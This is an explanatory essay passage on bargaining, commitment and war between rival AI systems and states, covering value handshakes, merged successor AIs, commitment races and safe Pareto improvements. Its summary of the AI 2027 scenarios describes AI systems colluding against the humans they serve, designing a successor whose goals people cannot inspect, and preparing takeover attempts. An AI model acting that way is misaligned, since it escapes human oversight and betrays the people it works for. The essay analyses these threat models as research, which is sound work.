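If the shift is small, the rising party has a different objection, which is that it does better by waiting. With a rise to only 0.6, the declining party would not attack, and peace without a merger is worth 0.456 per round to the rising party, more than the 0.40 it would get from a successor based on today's odds. The rising party may therefore refuse a successor based on present strength when the alternative is a peace in which its position keeps improving, even though it would accept one to avoid war.

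Participants in the 2017 discussion also worried that a party might prolong the negotiations while it gained power, or exaggerate its forces, as North Korea was said to have done with wooden missiles. Any rule based on strength rewards both tactics. A rule based on future strength would also reward a party for persuading others that it was about to grow stronger.

How much each party dislikes risk also matters. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers the United States and China before either has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take nearly all future resources. Each has an even chance of getting 10,000 units of resources and otherwise keeps 1. If each values every tenfold increase equally, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, but a deal could guarantee each of them 5,000.

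In the running example, there is a range of shares both sides would accept only because war destroys something. In Forethought's example, the range would be wide even without that destruction, because both sides fear ending up with almost nothing. Both would accept an even split until one side's chance of winning exceeds about 0.92. Forethought also finds that the expected gain from a deal shrinks as the parties learn who is likely to win, so they should prefer to agree early.

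Not every AI system would be this cautious. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, three AI systems divide the universe. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, yet they get 25 and 50 per cent respectively. Elara-3, which acts for the United States and its allies, accepts the remaining 25 per cent because it is averse to risk and the loss of life. These figures are invented, so they are not evidence of what real systems would agree to, but they illustrate how far the shares can depart from the odds of victory when one side fears war much more than the other.

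#### A weight is not a share

A successor that weights paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4 could still make no thumbtacks. If every unit of matter yields either one paperclip or one thumbtack, each unit scores 0.6 as a paperclip and 0.4 as a thumbtack, so the successor makes only paperclips. With equal weights, every mix scores the same, and the parties would need a separate rule to choose one. A commenter in the 2019 discussion similarly argued that if one goal turns out to be much harder to pursue, the successor may ignore it completely, and chance events may determine which goal that is.

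The parties could avoid this by writing the 60–40 split directly into the successor's goal, or by letting it draw lots once to decide which goal to pursue. They could also have it value each additional paperclip or thumbtack less than the last. If *x* is the fraction of matter that goes into paperclips, a successor that maximises 0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln(1 − *x*) will choose *x* = 0.6.

The parties would also need a common scale for their goals. A system that awards itself ten points per paperclip behaves exactly like one that awards itself one point, but its goal counts for ten times as much when the successor adds the two together. One remedy is to score each party's worst possible outcome as 0 and its best as 1, but each party then has reason to misdescribe those outcomes.

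### When the parties expect different things

So far the parties have agreed about the world and differed only in what they want. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two players who build a machine to act for both of them but disagree about how the world works, even though each knows what the other believes. Critch asks which policies for the machine are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other.

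Critch shows that when two players with different beliefs build a machine together, a Pareto optimal machine has to judge how well an action serves each player by that player's own beliefs. It must also change the weights on the players' goals over time, in favour of whoever better predicted what the machine would observe. The obvious design, which gives the machine a single set of beliefs and has it maximise a fixed weighted sum of the players' goals, is not generally Pareto optimal.

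The proof treats the machine as though someone had tossed a weighted coin before it started. If the coin came up heads, the world works as the first player believes and only that player's goals count. If tails, the same holds for the second player. The machine never sees the coin, but its observations tell it how the coin probably landed. If player *j* starts with weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, its weight after a series of actions and observations is proportional to

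*w<sub>j</sub>* × (the probability that *j* gave to those observations, given those actions)

Suppose the declining party starts with a weight of 0.6 and the rising party with 0.4. They are building a new kind of power plant, which the declining party thinks will work with probability 0.3 and the rising party with probability 0.9. If it works, their weights become proportional to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the declining party's weight falls to about 0.33. If it fails, their weights become proportional to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the declining party's weight rises to about 0.91.

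Both parties like this arrangement in advance. The declining party expects an average weight of about 0.74 and the rising party about 0.61, each by its own beliefs. They are in effect betting their influence over the successor, and each thinks the odds are in its favour. When both hold the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same factor, so their relative influence doesn't change. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a follow-up to this result, notes that fixed weights are then optimal again.

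A party can lose most of its influence in this way. If three such plants work in a row, and each party considers them independent, the declining party's weight falls from 0.6 to about 0.05. The successor can settle this bet without starting a war because the losing party no longer exists, whereas a party that loses a drawing of lots and remains in existence has a reason to fight. But the successor can settle only disagreements on which it receives evidence. If the parties disagreed about who would have won their war, a successful merger would leave that question unsettled unless the successor could simulate the war convincingly.

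When a commenter raised Critch's paper in the 2019 discussion, Wei Dai replied that AI systems able to merge would probably use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two systems following such a procedure would combine into a third that also followed it. He suspected that updateless decision theory might already qualify. An agent following this theory chooses in advance what it will do after every possible observation, instead of revising its beliefs as it goes.

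Wei Dai added that he had not thought about this for long and was setting aside uncertainty about mathematical and logical facts, as Critch's paper does. A trick from the 2017 discussion suggests why the reply might work. An agent that thinks a coin is 90 per cent likely to land heads makes the same choices as one that thinks heads is 50 per cent likely but cares nine times as much about what happens after heads as after tails. The parties could therefore restate their different beliefs as differences in how much they care about each outcome, and fix the combined goal once. In the power plant example, the successor would still do more for the rising party if the plant worked, but its goal would not have changed.

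### Whether there are goals to combine

Weighted sums require each party to have a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number according to how much the party wants it. In the 2019 discussion, Richard Ngo doubted that AI systems would have one in usable form. Even if a system behaved as if it were maximising something, the relevant information might be somewhere inside a neural network and hard to write down.

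Wei Dai answered that nobody has to write the parties' goals down. The parties could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and train a new system to maximise a weighted average of their outputs. They would probably still have to inspect those parts to set the weights fairly. If some systems could not separate their goals from the rest of their minds, he expected that other systems, nearly as intelligent, could do so and would outcompete them because they could merge. As with readable designs, though, power may shift before the parties can redesign themselves.

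The parties could avoid the problem by agreeing on a successor without combining their utility functions. Two companies can agree on a chief executive without writing down everything they want. AI 2027 allows for this, since the successor can pursue a compromise between the parties' interests or obey a treaty they have written. According to the scenario, designing such a system is impossible today but will be easy once developers know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend.

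A treaty-bound successor needs no formula for the parties' goals, but each party still has to predict how the successor would act in situations the treaty doesn't mention, and whether the party would like the result. Suppose one party would get 0.6 if the successor interpreted the treaty as expected, but sees a one in four chance that the successor will interpret it in a way that leaves the party nothing. The merger is then worth only 0.45 to that party, less than the 0.48 it would get from a war. An error in the successor's design is also harder to correct than a bad treaty between separate parties, because the parties who would object no longer exist.

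Human control may be another obstacle. Developers may want an AI system to be corrigible, so that people can shut it down or change how it works. Wei Dai pointed out that such a system seemingly could not merge with one that was not corrigible or that answered to different people. The successor would have to accept correction from someone, so the other party might have to hand control to its rival's owners.

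### A consensus AI between states

Recent proposals apply the handshake to states and the AI systems that act for them. In the race ending of AI 2027, American and Chinese AI systems propose to end an arms build-up with a successor called Consensus-1. They jointly design the program and its hardware, and under international monitoring the United States replaces all its chips that run the old system. Officially, the successor will serve both countries, but the real compromise is between the two AI systems, whose goals include neither country's interests. The joint design protects the two systems from each other but does not protect the humans, who cannot tell what goals Consensus-1 has. A declining party could be in the same position if it has fallen too far behind to understand the successor.

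*AI 2027* aims to predict what might happen, not to recommend it. Its follow-up gives more detail on how a deal would hold before the successor is ready. At first, Agent-4 and Deep-2's predecessor cooperate by mixing hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves throughout one company's research. Each would like to cooperate for as long as that helps it and then seize power alone, but neither does so because neither can succeed without the other.

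That isn't enough once Elara-3 joins the bargain, because it might soon be able to defeat both Agent-4 and Deep-2. The three systems therefore design a Consensus-1 of their own. To enforce their agreement, it has to run on most of the world's AI chips, which requires new chips that can't run anything else. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new system. They also watch for biological weapons and try to keep undeclared computing power below 5 per cent of the total. The deal could collapse at any time during this period, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 remain ready to attempt a takeover if it does.

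If a successor takes a year to build and power shifts within that year, the successor arrives after most of the danger has passed. The scenario avoids this by first halting every party's growth. While the successor is being built, peace depends on inspection and on the parties' ability to retaliate, as under an ordinary arms control treaty.

This Consensus-1 is also closer to an arbitrator than to a value handshake, since Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 all continue to exist and later collect their shares. The AI Futures Project reports that the scenario's author tried one ending without a Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. Because he had taken the idea from *AI 2027*, he wondered whether these problems reflected something real or only his own lack of imagination. He also thought the deal could just as easily have failed,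 and let it hold partly because that was easier to model.

Forethought discusses three ways great powers could enforce a deal. They could grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small breaches, but this fails if one of them can secretly build a decisive technology. They could renegotiate every 20 years or so, but whichever power is stronger by then will set the terms, so both may race to get ahead. Each could also install AI systems that damage its own side if it breaks the deal, though neither could easily verify that the other's system would do this.

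The parties could also merge their duplicated functions one at a time, as European states did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. Each would come to rely on the other before either had fully given up its independence. This resembles the gradual transfer of resources, except that the parties survive and the stronger one might eventually rebuild what it had shared. Forethought is unsure whether any such deal would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because the powers could combine several mechanisms. It also warns that human leaders may find the most promising mechanisms too strange or untested to rely on.

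finm (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, presented the same argument for discussion on a forum. A commenter, OscarD, proposed that the United States and China build one "consensus" superintelligence and give each country some influence over its decisions. He thought this would also solve the enforcement problem, since the two countries might need such a system to enforce any other deal. Another commenter, Will Aldred, called the proposal essentially a values handshake and noted that a merged power would present a united front to any alien civilisation.

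OscarD's argument applies once the joint system is in control, but he doesn't explain what would hold the two countries to the plan while they were building it. A third commenter, MichaelDickens, objected that two countries willing to cooperate on superintelligence should first agree not to build it until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe. Under such a ban, both countries would still exist, and each would have to trust the other not to build the system in secret.

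## Wars that the power to commit does not prevent, or makes possible

Suppose each AI system can restrict its later actions in code, its rivals can verify the restriction, and nothing can undo it. The rising party can then guarantee the declining party the 0.453 per round it needs, so the two no longer fight over the shift in power. They may still fight for other reasons, and some wars become possible only because the parties can bind themselves.

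### A rival whose strength is secret

Fearon's other explanation of war, private information, doesn't depend on anyone breaking a promise. Suppose no war can start before the next round. By then the rising party would win a war with probability 0.7 if its new weapon works and 0.4 if it doesn't, and only the rising party knows whether it works. The declining party, which thinks the weapon has a 20 per cent chance of working, can demand a share for all later rounds, and any deal will be perfectly binding.

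If the declining party demands 0.44, its rival accepts whether or not it has the weapon. If the declining party demands 0.68, a rival without the weapon accepts, because the remaining 0.32 equals what it expects from a war. A rival with the weapon expects 0.56 from a war and fights, which leaves the declining party with 0.24. The larger demand is worth 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.592 on average, so the declining party makes it despite a one in five chance of war. It would settle for 0.44 only if it thought the weapon was at least 55 per cent likely to work.

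A rival with a working weapon would want to say so, but the claim would not be credible, because a rival without one would say the same. A demonstration could prove the claim, but it may also weaken the advantage. If it taught the declining party enough to cut the rising party's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5, the declining party could then demand 0.60 of what is in dispute, leaving the rising party 0.40. The rising party does better to keep the weapon secret and fight, for an expected share of 0.56.

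*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses a similar case, adapted from an existing model of war. One country offers to split a territory without knowing whether the other's army is weak or strong. The second country could let inspectors in to verify its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country won't risk a sneak attack while it has to guess the weak point, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspection would remove the need to guess, so a strong country keeps the inspectors out. If the first country then thinks the other is unlikely enough to be strong, it offers less than a strong country will accept, and they fight.

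Their solution is a program that discloses information only to certain other programs. Each player submits a program that determines both what the player does and which programs receive its private information. If all the programs belong to an agreed set, they share everything and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits something else, the others share information only among themselves and punish that player. The weapon's owner could therefore limit disclosure to a program already committed not to use the information and to concede 0.60 to a rival with a working weapon. The owner then gets 0.60 instead of 0.56. The declining party gets 0.40 instead of 0.24 when the weapon works, and can still demand 0.68 when its rival cannot show a working weapon.

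DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can make any achievable outcome stable if it gives each player at least what the others could hold it to without revealing their private information. This includes every outcome that wastes nothing, so private information need not cause war. They also build a version that doesn't need exact copies, based on Oesterheld's program, which runs its opponent's program but occasionally cooperates without doing so. A player that cheats can gain a little against this version. Their bound on that gain is about 11 per cent of the highest payoff in the game when the chance of cooperating without running the opponent is 5 per cent, and about 2 per cent when the chance is 1 per cent.

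The theorem assumes that players can withhold information but cannot fake it. This is a strong assumption about military strength, which each side has reason to exaggerate. A party that shows its code to prove what it will do may also reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secrets in a separate module from the code that shows what the party will do. Alternatively, copies of the agents could read each other's full code inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything the other side's program had refused to disclose. Both sides would have to trust the box, and attacks on secure chips give some reason to doubt it.

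The players must also start with the same beliefs about what secrets each might have. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges doubts that separately developed AI systems would do so. Their starting beliefs might depend on accidents such as a network's random initial weights, and rationality does not require one reasonable set of beliefs over another. One system might then make a threat it considers credible while the other takes it for a bluff.

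### Demands that add up to more than the whole

Code that can bind a party to its promises can also bind it to its threats. Suppose the odds of winning a war stay at today's level, and the two parties would normally settle on 0.45 for the rising party and 0.55 for the declining one. The declining party threatens war unless it gets 0.65. Without binding code, the threat is not credible, because if refused, the declining party would still prefer 0.55 to the 0.48 it expects from a war. If the declining party's code forces it to carry out the threat, the rising party does best to give in, since the remaining 0.35 is more than the 0.32 it expects from a war.

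The rising party can also bind itself to accept no less than 0.50. Each cell below gives the rising party's payoff first.

| | Declining party stays flexible | Declining party binds itself to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising party stays flexible | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| Rising party binds itself to 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | war: 0.32 and 0.48 |

If both parties bind themselves, their demands add up to 1.15 and they fight. Neither would bind itself if it knew that the other already had. But if they choose without knowing, the rising party gains on average by binding itself if it thinks its rival is less than 62.5 per cent likely to do so. The declining party gains on average if it thinks its rival is less than about 83 per cent likely to do so. If each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other will bind itself, both do, and they fight a war that would not have happened if neither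 had been able to commit.

These commitments can lead to war even when each party demands only what it considers fair. The declining party may think output should be divided in proportion to the odds of winning, which gives it 0.60. The rising party may think each side should get its outside option plus half of what peace saves, which gives it 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42. If each binds itself to refuse anything less, their demands add up to 1.02, which exceeds total output by 0.02, and they fight a war that destroys 0.20.

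Torges argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent this. There are many reasonable rules for dividing a surplus, and different rules favour different parties, so the parties would have to bargain over the rule too. People brought up in different societies also learn different rules. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites research in which average offers by Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent of the money, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. AI systems with different training might also learn different rules. But Torges also thinks advanced systems might reason their way to a rule both could accept, provided that nobody had already locked them into different ones.

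### The race to bind first

In the table, a party that binds itself first gets the better deal, as long as the other finds out before making its own choice. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this can push agents to commit before they have thought carefully. In his account, agents that choose only by expected consequences will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves.

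Committing "first" mostly means committing before learning about the rival, rather than at an earlier time. An agent that has learned of its rival's commitment will adapt to it. The agents would be better off as a group if they all studied the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet many years later they are locked into all-out war.

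Kokotajlo argues that even if people rarely carry out terrible threats, AI systems might, because an AI system could make a lifelong commitment just by changing its code, and reputation may restrain it less if its threats are devastating enough. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) claimed that an agent could escape the problem by not simulating its rival until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to say that the scheme could keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from ending in disaster.

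Kokotajlo doesn't discuss shifting power, but a coming shift makes the race to commit first more urgent for the declining party. At today's odds, the rising party would rather accept anything above 6.4 rounds of output than fight, so a declining party that bound itself first could demand almost 13.6 of the 20 rounds. The declining party has only one round to profit from a threat, because once its rival's chance of winning has risen to 0.7, it can expect at most 9.36, less than the 9.6 it would get from fighting today.

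The rising party can foresee this, so it has reason to bind itself in the same round to keep at least 10.4, which would leave its rival with no more than a war is worth to it. In this race, the declining party also gains by committing before it has inspected its rival, an inspection it has to make in the same round.

Two AI systems could clash over incompatible commitments even if each intended to disclose its own immediately. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verification is slow, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done.

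### Why conditional commitments may not be enough

The obvious remedy is a conditional commitment, such as "demand 60 per cent unless the other side has bound itself to an incompatible demand." But a rival that can read this program will see that committing to a high demand makes it yield. If the program's owner expects this, they may prefer an unconditional demand. DiGiovanni gives an example of a program that exploits such flexibility. It demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half.

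*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how programs that read each other's code can still end up in conflict. Two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. Suppose each owner expects the other to submit a program that insists on its own owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that never gives way. Each owner's best reply is then a program that never gives way, so both submit one and the meeting doesn't happen.

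Each owner has acted rationally given its beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. In program equilibrium, the players have correct beliefs about each other's programs, though nothing guarantees that two AI systems will when they first meet.

### Replacing the war and keeping the demands

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. It doesn't require the parties to agree on a fair split. They can keep their incompatible demands and agree only on something less destructive than war for when those demands clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues build this into a renegotiation program:

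```
if the other program does not renegotiate:
    follow the original strategy
else if the original strategies avoid war:
    carry them out
else if both programs name the same replacement for war:
    carry out the replacement
else:
    carry out the original strategies
```

The parties might replace the war with a simulated war, or with a lottery that has the same odds, and perfect binding would stop the loser from fighting afterwards. After a clash over 0.50 and 0.65, a lottery would give the rising party 0.40 on average and the declining party 0.60, instead of the war payoffs in the table.

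But a less destructive substitute for war also changes what the parties demand. In the table, the rising party gave way to a bound rival because it got 0.35 by giving way and 0.32 from war. With the lottery it gets 0.40 by standing firm, so it now gains by binding itself whatever its rival does. So does the declining party, which gets 0.60 from the lottery and 0.50 from giving way. Both therefore bind themselves, and if one of them turns out not to have a renegotiation program, they fight a real war. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks. A party would therefore agree to the replacement only if agreeing did not lead its rival to demand more. Researchers have not settled exactly how to state this condition.

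The programs must also specify the same replacement, and the parties might disagree about that too. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other program. They prove that, under certain assumptions, players always have reason to include enough outcomes to guarantee each player at least its lowest payoff among the outcomes that waste nothing. In the meeting game, this guarantees each owner a payoff of at least 1.

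In the running example, this guarantee adds nothing. Giving one party everything wastes nothing but leaves the other with zero, so the guaranteed minimum is zero, and both parties already expect more than that from a war. The guarantee matters for wars that are worse than surrender. Torges thinks a nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 would probably have been worse than surrender for both governments. The proof also assumes that the players choose their programs independently and are sure that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni has since written that the algorithm behind the proof needs reworking, because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which encourages other players to exploit it.

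An agent can limit the harm from extortion by adopting a *surrogate goal*. It builds a successor that keeps its real goal but cares slightly more about something the agent itself considers worthless, such as a certain monument. A rival then does better to threaten the monument than the real goal. The successor concedes as often as before, but if it refuses, the rival destroys only the monument. A surrogate goal would not stop a declining party that attacks to take its rival's factories, because that party isn't trying to extract a concession.

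A rival has to inspect the successor closely to know that its new goal is real. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that need only commitments anyone can check afterwards from what the parties did. In their example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. If both announce, they get 2 each. If one sends its navy and the other announces, they get 5 and 0 respectively. If both send navies, they fight and get −10 each.

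The countries instead write their choices on paper and commit to a lottery over real actions for each pair of choices. The new payoffs are 3.2 each, 5 and 2, and −5.5 each. No payoff is lower than before, and each country ranks the outcomes in the same order. If the countries play the paper game as they would have played the original, neither ends up worse off. But if both write "navy", they still go to war five times out of eight. The scheme also relies on reputation or courts to punish a country that ignores the result, and these may do little to deter an AI system that has outgrown its rivals.

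The parties have to adopt any of these schemes before they lock in something that rules it out. DiGiovanni expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default but worries that an early system or its developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid its system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans, nobody could approve a change, and the system could never adopt a surrogate goal.

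### Whether threats are harder to verify than promises

The means of commitment might also favour promises over threats. Leskelä points out that many ways of verifying an intention require effort from the party to be convinced. The declining party will readily study a promise of 0.46 per round, because it gains if the promise is real. The target of a threat has no such reason to help, and may prefer not to learn more about it. A threatener could bind itself anyway, but Leskelä considers this unwise, since it would then have to carry out a threat that had never influenced anyone. She also hopes that an arbitrator built to verify commitments could follow minimal rules against extortion and refuse to serve threateners.

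Her exception is simple automatic devices, which are too crude for most agreements but work well for destructive threats. A machine that sets off a bomb unless a payment arrives is easy to explain. If AI systems can build such devices before they can read each other's code, they may be able to make threats before they can make detailed promises.

The asymmetry is weaker for demands like those in the table. A rising party that binds itself to demand 0.50 without checking whether its rival is bound gets 0.50 if the rival is not bound and 0.32 if it is. The rising party may prefer not to check if it thinks its rival is unlikely to be bound, but if it is wrong, its ignorance causes the war. Refusing to check makes threats less profitable only if the threatener expects the refusal and gives up in time.

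### Agents that are not of one mind

A coalition member might consist of thousands of copies or specialised subsystems, and the part that decides whether to go to war may not suffer all the losses.

Suppose one group of copies inside the rising party controls the party's weapons and receives half of its output. Under the usual split, the party gets 0.45, so the group gets 0.225. A war is worth only 0.32 to the whole party, but if the group expected to keep 80 per cent of that, it would expect 0.256 and choose to fight, even though the party as a whole would lose by it. The group gains from war if it expects to keep more than about 70 per cent.

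A perfect binding would prevent this attack if the party had already adopted it. But if the same group chooses the party's bindings, it has no reason to choose one that keeps the peace. It might also bind the party to an excessive demand, because the other copies would suffer most of the damage from a clash.

Out of its share of 0.45, the party could give the group 0.26 in return for keeping the peace. That would leave 0.19 for the other copies, who would get only 0.064 after a war. But the group would need assurance that the others would continue the transfers once it had given up its weapons, so the party would have to solve a commitment problem within itself before it could solve the one with its rival.

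How often this would happen depends on what the copies want. If they all care only about the total number of paperclips, they won't care which copy controls the factories, but if each wants to make the paperclips itself, they are competitors from the start. The goals of copies that start out the same could also diverge, so a party that was united when it signed an agreement may be divided by the time the agreement matters.
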